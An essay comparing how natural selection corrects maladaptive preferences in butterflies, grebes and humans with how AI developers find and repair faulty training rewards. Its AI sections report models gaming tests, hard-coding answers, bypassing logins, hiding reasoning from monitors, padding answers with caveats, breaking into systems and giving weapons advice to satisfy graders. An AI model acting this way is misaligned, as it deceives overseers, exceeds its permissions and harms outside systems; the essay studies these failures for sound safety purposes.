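Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly of western North America, went through such a reversal at Rabbit Meadow in California. The species has one generation a year. A female searches by sight for a plant, tastes it with her front feet, and lays eggs if she accepts it. Her young larvae cannot travel far, so their survival depends heavily on her choice. Her preferences are inherited rather than learned, which makes them simpler than the rewards that guide learning. But she will work for a suitable plant, and some females search for hours before accepting a second choice.

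The Rabbit Meadow butterflies used to lay their eggs mainly on *Pedicularis*, a long-lived plant. *Collinsia*, another plant, usually died before the larvae had eaten enough. From about 1967, loggers cleared patches of the forest, which killed the *Pedicularis* there. Fires after the logging fertilised the ground, so *Collinsia* lived longer. Larvae in the clearings soon survived better on *Collinsia* than larvae in the forest did on *Pedicularis*. By the mid-1980s the butterflies had colonised the larger clearings, and between 1984 and 1989 their preference shifted towards *Collinsia*.

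Much of the butterflies' inherited behaviour still suited the old plant, *Pedicularis*. In the clearings, females kept landing on a plant that looks like *Pedicularis*, tasting it and flying on. When researchers released females among *Pedicularis*, 89% laid eggs, compared with 20% of those released among *Collinsia*. The butterflies also preferred ageing *Collinsia* plants to blooming ones. This did limited damage while the effect of the fires kept the plants alive longer, but that effect wore off. In the mid-1980s, about 12% of egg clutches were lost because their plants died too early, compared with 61% in an experiment in 2002 and 2003.

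Frosts and other bad weather struck the clearings in 1989, 1990 and 1992, and the butterflies' preference had begun to evolve back towards *Pedicularis*. By 2002 they had abandoned *Collinsia*. Yet *Collinsia* could still have been the better plant. In the later experiment, the researchers brought in butterflies from Tamarack Ridge, 60 km away, where the population had long used *Collinsia*. The imported butterflies' offspring survived better on *Collinsia* than the local butterflies' offspring did on either plant. The local butterflies were therefore maladapted by Singer and Parmesan's test, and about twenty generations of using *Collinsia* had not corrected this.

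Learning is faster than selection, but it can also fall behind. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy …*, followed red-necked grebes on fish ponds in eastern Poland. In spring, small fish attracted adult birds to ponds that held year-old carp. By the time the chicks hatched, the fish were too large for them to eat and had used up much of their other food.

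The grebes learned from failure. Breeding birds left these poor ponds in 33 of 40 cases and good ponds in 12 of 53, and 25 of the 33 moves from poor ponds were to ponds that had been good the year before. But fish farmers often changed the stock between years, so a pond that had been good could now be poor. Staying after success and moving after failure works only if a pond's quality lasts from one year to the next.

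### Extinction at Schneider's Meadow

Strong selection changes a preference quickly, but it does so through deaths and lost offspring. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 animals that reproduce without mating, ten lack a harmful preference. If those ten and their descendants leave 1.2 young each and all the others leave 0.5, the population falls to about 70 before it recovers. If it starts with 1,000 animals and only one lacks the preference, it falls to about seven, and a spell of bad weather could then kill them all.

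Another population of Edith's checkerspot died out in this way, although its preference had been good until shortly before. At Schneider's Meadow in Carson City, Nevada, the butterflies originally laid their eggs on a local species of *Collinsia*. Cattle ranching brought in *Plantago lanceolata*, a European weed that stays green longer. In *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, Singer and Parmesan (2018) compared the two plants by placing eggs or young larvae on each. The table gives the percentage of groups in which some larvae survived.

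| Year | On *Collinsia* | On *Plantago* |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 33% | 70% |
| 1982 | 17% | 55% |
| 1985 | 62% | 84% |
| 1986 | 29% | 80% |

The 1985 figures cover the first ten days after hatching, while the others cover egg-laying to the second larval stage, so the two plants can be compared only within the same year. Larvae survived better on *Plantago* in every comparison, even though they grew about 18% more slowly on it. Larvae from a population that had never met *Plantago* survived on it just as well as local larvae, so the advantage existed from the start.

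The preference then evolved quickly. About 7% of the females tested preferred *Plantago* in 1982, around 50% did in 1990, and all did in 2005 and 2007. Differences in preference were strongly heritable, and the change also appeared in laboratory-raised butterflies. A severe frost in January 1988 reduced the population to a small sheltered area without *Collinsia*, so some of the later change may reflect which butterflies happened to survive there. The testers also knew which year it was, which could have influenced their judgement, although a change from 7% to 100% is hard to explain that way.

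In 1993 Singer, Parmesan and the ecologist Chris Thomas warned that the butterflies might come to depend on a practice that people could change faster than the insects could evolve. Late in 2005, after the owner's death, the meadow was sold and the cattle left. By March 2007 grass had grown up around 96% of the *Plantago* plants. In 2015, egg-laying sites measured about 7°C cooler on such plants than on exposed ones, a serious problem for an insect that needs warmth. Searches from 2008 to 2012 found no butterflies.

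Singer and Parmesan infer the cause partly from other butterflies that declined when grazing stopped. The distribution of the plants supports their inference. Most *Collinsia* grew on drier ground that stayed open, and butterflies that still laid eggs on it would probably have survived. But the tests found no such butterflies left in the population. Until the cattle left, females that laid eggs on *Plantago* had more surviving young, so selection steadily removed the preference for *Collinsia* that the population would later need.

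In 2013 or 2014, butterflies from elsewhere recolonised the meadow. The nearest known population was almost 38 km away. The researchers found nine groups of larvae, all on *Collinsia*. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer counts this as one of six changes of host plant that he and his colleagues have seen in 50 years of studying the species.

Singer and Parmesan point out that the case does not fit the usual definition of an evolutionary trap. In most traps, the new option is harmful from the beginning. Here the new option was so good that the butterflies lost their alternative, and the harm came when people took the new option away.

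### Sugar and drugs in humans

In *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argued that pure drugs, and direct ways of taking them such as injection, are new in human evolution. Pleasure usually follows something that tended to help our ancestors reproduce, such as food or company. A drug acts directly on the brain and produces the pleasure without the benefit. Nesse and Berridge also distinguished liking a drug from wanting it. The brain systems behind wanting can keep a person taking a drug that no longer gives any pleasure.

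Sugar is a less extreme case, because sweet food really does contain energy and does harm mainly when people eat too much of it.

Several of the conditions for persistence apply to drugs. Doctors began using hypodermic syringes in the 1850s, about seven generations ago. Even with an advantage of 0.1, an allele that protected people from addiction would have risen from 10% to just 18% in that time. Most people who try a drug do not become dependent, which makes the average advantage smaller. The brain systems that drugs affect also lead people to seek food, sex and company, so an allele that weakened those systems could do more harm than good.

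It is easier to show that sugar harms health than that it reduces reproduction. Sugar causes tooth decay, and high intake contributes to weight gain, which raises the risk of type 2 diabetes and heart disease. These diseases often appear in middle age or later, after most people have had their children. Obesity can also make it harder to conceive, but that alone does not show how it affects the total number of children people have.

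In *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population* (2010), Sean Byars, Stephen Stearns and colleagues examined women in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health survey in Massachusetts. Based on how many children the women had, they predicted that the next generations would become slightly stouter. Pregnancy can itself add weight, and the study did not measure anyone's taste for sugar. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever harms health also reduces reproduction.

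The evidence on drugs is stronger. In a 2013 study using records of about 2.3 million people in Sweden, Robert Power and colleagues compared psychiatric patients with their unaffected siblings and the general population. Patients with substance abuse had fewer children than average. Addiction may not have caused the whole difference, because poverty or another illness could contribute both to addiction and to having fewer children. The patients' siblings had slightly more children than average, so some alleles that increase the risk of addiction may also favour reproduction.

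### The dispute over mismatch explanations

A mismatch explanation attributes a harmful trait to a difference between the present environment and the one in which the trait evolved. Critics object that such explanations are often just plausible stories, because nobody has measured fitness in either environment. Mortier and Bonte similarly argue that biologists studying wild animals have been too quick to call something a trap without knowing what the animals preferred, or how they chose before the environment changed.

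In many checkerspot populations, larvae starve because their plants die too early. Singer and Parmesan argue that the butterflies' later timing is worthwhile despite these deaths, because a female that spends longer growing lays more eggs. The starvation therefore need not be a mismatch caused by a changing climate, though it looks like one.

Even the claim that drugs are new is in dispute. In *Revealing the Paradox of Drug Reward in Human Evolution* (2008), Roger Sullivan, Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein pointed out that nicotine and several other common drugs are plant toxins, which evolved to deter animals from eating the plants. Human genes for enzymes that break down such toxins show signs of long exposure to them. If our ancestors regularly met these substances, novelty alone cannot explain why people find them rewarding. Nesse and Berridge's argument is stronger for purified drugs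 and injection, which are recent.

Defenders of mismatch explanations can reply that parts of an explanation are testable even though no one can measure the fitness of ancestral humans. Researchers can check whether a cue still predicts the benefit it once did, compare populations with different diets, and count the children of people living now. A doctor who claims only that sugar harms health does not need to show that it lowers reproduction, because welfare and reproduction are different standards. The count of children matters for the further claim that selection is now acting against a preference. There is some evidence of this for severe addiction, but no measurement has shown that people with a stronger taste for sugar leave fewer surviving children.

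## How developers find and repair a faulty reward

A developer can rewrite a faulty reward in an afternoon, without waiting for a mutation or for generations of animals to die. But the developer has to notice the harm first, whereas natural selection acts against a harmful reward even if nobody notices. Once developers have noticed the harm, they trace the exploit to a particular reward or training environment, choose a repair, and deal with what the policy has already learned. They then check the repaired environment again, which Anthropic calls re-certifying it, and resume training.

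Much of the recent experience with faulty rewards comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A language model first learns from large amounts of text, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program or a second model provides the reward.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build many of the programming tasks. They pick a bug that has already been fixed in a public software project, set the project back to its state before the fix, and give the agent a description of the bug. The reward comes from tests that the agent does not see, which fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

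Such an environment can have several loopholes that let an agent earn the same reward as it would for honest work. The agent may be able to delete or edit tests, write code that only handles the inputs in the tests, or make the program stop early and report success. If the developers prepared the project carelessly, the agent's copy may still contain its later history, where the agent can look up the real fix.

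### Noticing the exploit

Developers cannot tell from a rising reward that the reward is faulty. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter programming model on contest problems. They based the reward on an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes and used a complete set, kept out of training, to measure whether the programs worked. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%.

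Developers outside an experiment seldom have a complete set of tests, because they would use it as the reward if they did. They rely on monitors, spot checks and user complaints, all of which may reveal a fault late. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training.

The system card, a report that Anthropic published with the Claude 4 models in 2025, gives an example of this tendency. Researchers asked Sonnet 3.7, from the previous generation, for a function that calculates integrals and supplied four tests, one with a deliberately wrong answer. The model wrote a correct function, which failed the faulty test, and then added lines that returned the expected number for each of the four tests. When the researchers told it not to do this and to report any incorrect test, it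 still added such a line for the faulty one. Claude Opus 4, given the same request, reported that the test was wrong.

Anthropic studied Sonnet 3.7's exploits while training the Claude 4 models, then compared all three models. The table shows the share of attempts that counted as hacks.

| Measure | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks prone to hacking, judged by a monitor | 44% | 9% | 4% |
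| The same kind of tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hack | 80% | 19% | 7% |

All four measures improved by very different amounts. Between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the monitor's figure fell to an eleventh of its former level, while the hidden-test figure only halved. Honest mistakes can also cause hidden-test failures, which may explain part of the difference. The models differ in many ways besides their training environments, so the table cannot show which change helped most.

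### Tracing the exploit to its source

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of fault. In the first, the reward itself is wrong. The agent does something that the scoring rules allow but nobody wanted, and developers have to change what earns reward. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or missing restriction in the environment lets the agent get around the task, and developers have to repair the environment. For example, if a project copy still contains the real fix, the environment is at fault, because passing the tests is still a sensible thing to reward. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

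Some environments are faulty because nobody can complete the task honestly. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' behaviour, Anthropic described computer-use tasks where a defect blocked the intended solution. The model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes responded by making up data, guessing large numbers of passwords or bypassing logins, and reasoned that this was acceptable because the website was only a simulation.

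A fault in the reward can be harder to find, because no single answer looks wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level still seemed harmless, and OpenAI did not find the cause.

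The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one named Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI then compared training outputs in which the model had attempted the same task with and without creature words. One reward, which developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it scored the outputs with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but they happened to be common in the playful writing that the reward favoured.

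The reward explained the mentions of goblins under the Nerdy personality but not the ones elsewhere. OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality's instructions, although the reward applied only with them. The company concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. The parallel rise fits that explanation, but a separate cause that acted in both settings would produce it too. OpenAI also found creature words in the examples it used for further training. Some of these examples came from earlier models, so a habit that one model had learned from the reward could pass to the next by imitation.

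Developers cannot always trace a fault to its cause. Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of another fault in Mythos 5, a tendency to explain away evidence that its actions affected real systems. The company found milder examples in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause.

### Closing the loophole

Once developers know the source of an exploit, the most direct repair is to make the exploit impossible or remove its reward. They can remove the later history from a software project, put the tests where the agent cannot edit them, or stop rewarding creature words. Honest attempts still earn their reward, and developers do not have to catch each new use of the exploit.

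In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested tighter environments on fully trained models that work with tools. The rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed about 83% of tasks either way, so the restrictions did not hinder honest work. Protecting the scoring process helped most, followed by limiting access to files, and the measures worked best in combination. Because the models did not learn during the test, the lower rate reflects fewer opportunities to cheat, and the models may have been just as ready to use any that remained.

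Developers who find a faulty reward need a way to decide what should replace it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method that corrects a proxy reward in rounds, using comparisons between pairs of attempts. If the best policy under the corrected reward stays the same from one round to the next, that policy is guaranteed to perform at least as well as a chosen reference policy. This guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the corrected reward agree with every comparison collected so far and that the comparisons reflect how far each attempt fell short of the best possible course. People comparing two long pieces of software may not judge them reliably enough to meet that last condition.

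The main limit of closing loopholes is that developers must know about them. Developers can also mistake the visible form of an exploit for its mechanism. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found in simulations of rule-making that the exploit then continues in a form that complies with the revised rule.

### Penalising detected exploits

Sometimes developers cannot close a loophole without spoiling the task. For example, an agent that has to repair a test suite needs permission to edit tests. In such cases, developers can leave the loophole open and have a monitor read each attempt and reduce the reward when it detects an exploit. One monitor can cover many environments, and it may recognise exploits that nobody has listed.

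Penalizing exploits that a monitor detects makes the monitor part of the reward, so its mistakes become loopholes. An exploit it detects earns less than honest work, but one it misses earns as much as before. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that such penalties reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. He adds that a penalty based on a model's chain of thought can lead the model to hide its reasoning while it continues to hack the reward.

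Developers can avoid putting pressure on a model to evade a monitor by using the monitor only to find faulty environments, which they then repair. Anthropic took a related precaution in the summer of 2026, when it added a monitor to its training environments to detect attempts to break out of them. The company modified the design so that training would not reward the model for evading the monitor.

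### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. If they find that the model has learned an exploit, they can go back to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared, repair the environment and train again from there. This removes the learned behaviour without anyone having to work out how the model stores it.

Going back also discards everything useful that the model learned in the meantime and wastes the computing time used to train it. These losses grow each day the exploit goes unnoticed. If the developers have not repaired the environment, the model is likely to learn the exploit again.

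Choosing which earlier checkpoint to return to is also difficult. At intervals during training, Beigi and colleagues questioned their model about examples of exploits. Its answers began to explain how the exploits worked at around step 103, but its use of exploits did not reach a quarter of its own attempts until about step 164. A checkpoint from between those steps would hack much less than the final model, but it would already have some of the knowledge that hacking requires.

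### Changing the instructions

The fourth repair, called inoculation prompting, leaves the faulty reward as it is and changes what the developers ask for. If a reward favours programs that pass only the given tests, the developers ask for such programs during training. They drop this request when people later use the model. They hope the model will have learned to cheat when asked, rather than to cheat in general.

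In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate solutions to programming problems, all of which passed the visible test by returning a fixed answer. The model learned to cheat in the same way when the training instructions were ordinary, but it cheated less on later ordinary requests if the training instructions had asked for such solutions. With two of the four wordings of those instructions, it also solved more problems correctly than before training, although the training data contained no correct solutions. The researchers suggest that it still learned to follow instructions and to write code in the proper form.

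The exact wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a mathematics problem was always right, which taught it to agree with users. Instructing the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this effect much more than instructing it to "respond as if" the solution was correct. In general, the wordings that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training worked best when used during training, though there were exceptions.

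These experiments trained models by imitation, on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, and an instruction to cheat can make it discover exploits sooner. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this situation with 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so cheating was often the only way to pass. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt.

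Cheating also affected how the models behaved in other situations. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. In another, it could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it. On a combination of such tests, models that had learned to cheat under ordinary instructions scored higher for misbehaviour than models that had never learned to cheat. Models that had learned to cheat under instructions describing it as acceptable scored about the same as those that had never learned.

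In this experiment, the instructions prevented the wider harm but not the exploit itself. The method is most useful when developers cannot find or close every loophole, but a model that spends its training on exploits still misses the practice it would get from honest attempts. The evidence is also mixed. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no benefit when they tried to reproduce it with other models. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

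Jose and Stastny also tried giving models the same message before reinforcement learning, by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's answers about an exploit are therefore a poor guide to how learning that exploit will change its behaviour.

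### Habits that outlast the reward

Correcting a reward changes what a model learns next but does not by itself remove what it has already learned. Beigi and colleagues tested this by replacing the faulty tests with the complete ones at about step 180, when 40% of their model's attempts were hacks. The share of hacks fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would have called the repair a success.

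After 80 steps of training with the correct reward, the researchers brought back the faulty one. Within 22 steps, the model was again hacking in a quarter of its attempts, which had taken 164 steps when starting from the untrained model. Its answers to direct questions about exploits had hardly changed during the 80 steps with the correct reward, and it could still explain why a wrong program would pass the faulty tests.

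A likely reason is that training can only discourage what a model does. Once the model almost never tries an exploit, a correct reward has few attempts to penalise, and the underlying ability remains. That ability is not harmful in itself, since a good software reviewer also needs to recognise a program that passes bad tests. The experiment used a single model and known loopholes, and ran for only 80 steps. Longer training might have weakened the habit further.

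OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training examples. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5. OpenAI never offered that model to the public with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Employees noticed this when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The company added a line to the standing instructions that Codex gives the model before each conversation, rather than retraining the model. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the line appeared twice and also told the model not to mention raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who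 want the model to mention the creatures again.

Developers can also train against a habit by rewarding its opposite. Anthropic takes an existing environment, makes the task impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only if it stops and accepts failure. In one comparison, it continued training a checkpoint of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such environments. On a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where higher is worse, the average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. In the released version of Mythos 5, which trained without these environments, it fell only to about 4.1.

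Anthropic had left them out partly because early versions seemed to make the model lazy, and because employees found the model more usable without them. The company now considers that decision a mistake.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's August 2026 account describes how a large company combines these repairs. After the late discovery with Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic built a handful of monitors to watch for unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning. It later expanded them into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

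In February 2026, the company saw signs of reward hacking in a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and its replies. Some environments had mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks that didn't mention one. The model had also exploited a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats to its answers.

Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned either habit, discarding three days of training. It then changed the environments that had produced these habits and resumed training. If the company had found the notes only at the end of training, as it nearly did with Sonnet 3.7, it would have had to either discard far more work or try to train the habit away.

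By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its review system could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the automated review flagged. The company also discovered that some training runs had accidentally exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning, which would make later exploits harder to notice.

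Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, is more critical of this error in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). The error affected about 8% of the chains of thought for Mythos and had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after that one.

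In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It wrote a specification that every reward and environment had to meet, including safeguards against exposing the chain of thought, and rebuilt the review process. The teams that had built the environments used the time to test and repair them. Each repaired environment had to pass the new review before returning to training.

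During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. The faults included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, so the share with exploitable loopholes was smaller. Anthropic does not report that share separately.

The automated review still missed some faults, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left the faulty environments in training. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss. It also wants to reduce false alarms, since people who see many of them tend to stop taking warnings seriously.

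A separate pause followed in the summer, when Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after learning that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that OpenAI had paused some of its own training for two weeks after a similar incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

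### How a backlog grows

A company might need to stop everything for a month if faulty environments arrive faster than it can repair them. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from Anthropic, suppose that developers produce 1,000 new environments a week, 100 of them faulty, and that the company can repair 60 a week. The backlog then grows by 40 a week, reaching 400 after ten weeks and 2,080 after a year.

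If production stops and repairs continue at 60 a week, a four-week freeze removes 240 of the 400. If the people who normally build environments help and the rate doubles to 120, four weeks is enough to clear all 400. But the backlog grows again as soon as production resumes, unless something else has changed. To keep it stable, the company must produce no more than 600 environments a week, reduce the share of faulty ones to 6%, or repair 100 a week.

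The calculation so far assumes that the company knows which environments are faulty. Suppose instead that the automated review flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones each week, and also 90 of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers then receive 170 warnings, more than half of them false. If they wrongly dismiss eight of the correct warnings, they send 72 faulty environments for repair. The company repairs 60, so the repair queue grows by 12. The other 28 faulty environments, which were missed or dismissed, go into training. The number of unrepaired environments still rises by 40 a week, but a manager who watches the queue sees only 12 of them.

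Those 28 environments may do more damage than the 12 in the queue, because they are in training and the model can learn an exploit each time it practises on one. While an environment is in the queue, the company loses the use of a training task.

### Training a model on 80 hackable environments

Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on unrepaired environments to find out how they would affect the model. Its post *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes the experiment most fully. Researchers collected 80 real environments. Monitoring had caught a model reward hacking in some of them during a training run, and a quality review had found loopholes in the others.

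The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would do harm for the sake of a task. In simulated tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. It tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat.

One of the simulations was based on an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test. The simulation asked the model to find a secret piece of information. The only way to get it was to take over an internal system, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and use what this revealed to read private data. The researchers kept each step technically easy to measure the model's willingness rather than its skill.

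The model trained on the hackable environments attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%). Eight models that Anthropic releases to customers, including the ordinary version of Opus 4.8, did so in none of their runs.

The comparison with ordinary Opus 4.8 is good evidence that the extra training made the difference, but it doesn't show whether the exploits were responsible or whether any further training of that length and kind would have had some effect. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of their environment with every loophole closed. Those models did not show the rise in misbehaviour, which suggests that the exploits caused it.

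The experiment is weaker evidence about what happens in production. Researchers chose the 80 environments because they were hackable, whereas most environments in Anthropic's normal mix passed review even before the April repairs. A small share of faulty environments among many sound ones might do much less harm, or a different kind of harm. The production models also received other training meant to make them behave well, so the repaired environments may not be the only reason they scored zero. Anthropic, which is assessing its own work, thinks its repairs are a major reason for the difference.

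The tests also had limits. Another language model invented the responses of the computer systems, and a model may act differently when it detects a simulation than when it treats the damage as real. The zeros also apply only to this scenario. In a different simulation, where the only solution to a security exercise lay outside the permitted systems, the production model Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Its two successors did so in 31% and 33%. The automated tester in that simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

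## Speed, foresight and what each process can notice

Natural selection and developers can both replace a reward that has led to harmful behaviour, but they differ at almost every step. The table compares the usual case of each.

| | Natural selection | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a change | Carriers of one allele leave more young than carriers of another | Someone sees an exploit, or a monitor flags one |
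| Where candidate changes come from | New mutations, and alleles already in the population | An explanation of the fault, earlier repairs, trial and error |
| What decides between them | Reproduction and chance | Tests, monitors and the developers' judgement |
| How long a change takes | A few generations to many thousands | Hours to months |
| Who bears the cost of error | Animals that die early or leave fewer young | Users and outsiders whom the model harms, and the company, which loses training time |
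| How a change can reverse | The old allele must still exist or arise again, and regain an advantage | Developers return to an earlier checkpoint or restore the old environment |

Natural selection corrects a faulty reward only if some individuals die or have fewer offspring. Developers can test a repair on a copy of the model in a simulated system, where a failure hurts nobody, and then delete the copy.

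Reversal is also more reliable for developers. Cockroaches in a building without bait can regain their taste for glucose because some of them usually still carry the old allele. But when the cattle left Schneider's Meadow, no butterflies there still preferred the old plant. A developer who has saved a checkpoint can return to it exactly, although this does not undo any damage the model has already caused.

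### Speed relative to the learner

Developers can correct a faulty reward in much less time than natural selection can. Glucose aversion took several years to spread among cockroaches, which is quick for natural selection, while Anthropic's month-long freeze was slow for a developer. But a faulty reward does damage through what an agent learns from it, so the amount of learning before the correction matters as well as the time elapsed.

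Selection can only correct the tastes of later generations, however quickly an animal learns to find poisoned food. But much of what the animal has learned is lost when it dies, and its young have to find the food for themselves. Developers usually carry a model's learned behaviour from one stage of training into the next, so an exploit can keep growing for as long as the faulty reward stays in use.

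In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how soon an exploit takes over. They trained small language models on programming exercises in 325 runs, with more than 19 million attempts in total. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

In each exercise, a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by satisfying a weaker check. In one version, the instructions mentioned a function that would run the tests but didn't show it, and the model could write its own, more lenient one. In the other, the weaker check used only the examples printed in the exercise, so a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to those examples.

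Each run of the larger of the two models, which has four billion parameters, took a little over 12 hours on four chips, or about 49 hours of chip time. Runs averaged 193 steps, at just under four minutes a step. A developer who started such a run in the evening could find the next morning that most attempts were hacks, and even a one-day repair would come after the run had ended. These times do not apply directly to the leading companies, which train much larger models for much longer, but those companies also have many more environments to check.

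Onset varied a good deal between runs with identical settings. When the researchers used five runs to estimate the median onset of five others, the estimate was off by 24% on average. Onset was also hard to predict from the model's behaviour before training. A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took much longer to reach onset.

The number of attempts matters because training can strengthen an exploit only after the model has tried it. Deng and colleagues normally had the model make 16 attempts at each of 16 exercises per step, and they found that hacking could begin at an earlier step with 32 or 64 attempts at each exercise. Suppose an exploit appears by chance in one attempt out of 1,000. A step with 16 attempts per exercise contains 256 attempts and has a 23% chance of including at least one hack. With 64 attempts per exercise, the step contains 1,024 attempts and the chance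 is 64%. For the same reason, a useful mutation appears sooner in a larger population of animals. However, the larger step also needs more computing, so hacking that begins at an earlier step may not begin after fewer hours of training.

Ordering the exercises from easy to hard, as developers often do, led to an earlier onset of the exploit in these experiments than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because honest solutions compete with the exploit, and the model produces few of them once only hard exercises remain.

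The arithmetic of the training method supports this explanation. The method compares each attempt with the others at the same exercise. It subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If all 16 attempts produce a working program and k of them earn full reward, the signal that strengthens each successful attempt is

√((16 − k)/k).

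If 11 honest solutions and one hack succeed, k is 12 and each gets a signal of 0.58. If only the hack succeeds, k is 1 and the hack gets a signal of 3.87, almost seven times as much, with no honest solution to strengthen alongside it.

Developers can also stop the learner, an advantage that measuring speed in calendar time or steps doesn't capture. When Anthropic suspended its riskier environments in the summer of 2026, its models learned nothing more from them, however long the review took. Natural selection cannot suspend a population's exposure to poison while a better allele spreads. For developers, the harmful delay is therefore the time before they notice an exploit, plus any time they keep training afterward, which can be long if there is a backlog of repairs.

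### Acting on the outcome or on a measurement

A cockroach that eats enough poisoned bait dies whether or not anyone sees it eat. If an allele made cockroaches appear to avoid the bait while still eating it, its carriers would die as often as before, so selection would not favor the allele.

Selection can favour deception between animals. Birds often leave a harmless fly alone if it looks like a wasp, so the fly lives longer and has more young. The fly deceives the bird, but its extra young are real, and there is no observer checking its reproduction that it could also deceive.

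Developers act on test results, a monitor's warnings and samples of a model's behaviour. If two models behave equally badly and only one leaves evidence, developers will correct only that one. When the evidence also affects the reward, training can favour exploits that leave none. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything, because some exploits happen to be harder to recognise and training strengthens those more often. Keeping the monitor's warnings out of the reward avoids this pressure, but developers will still repair only the faults they find.

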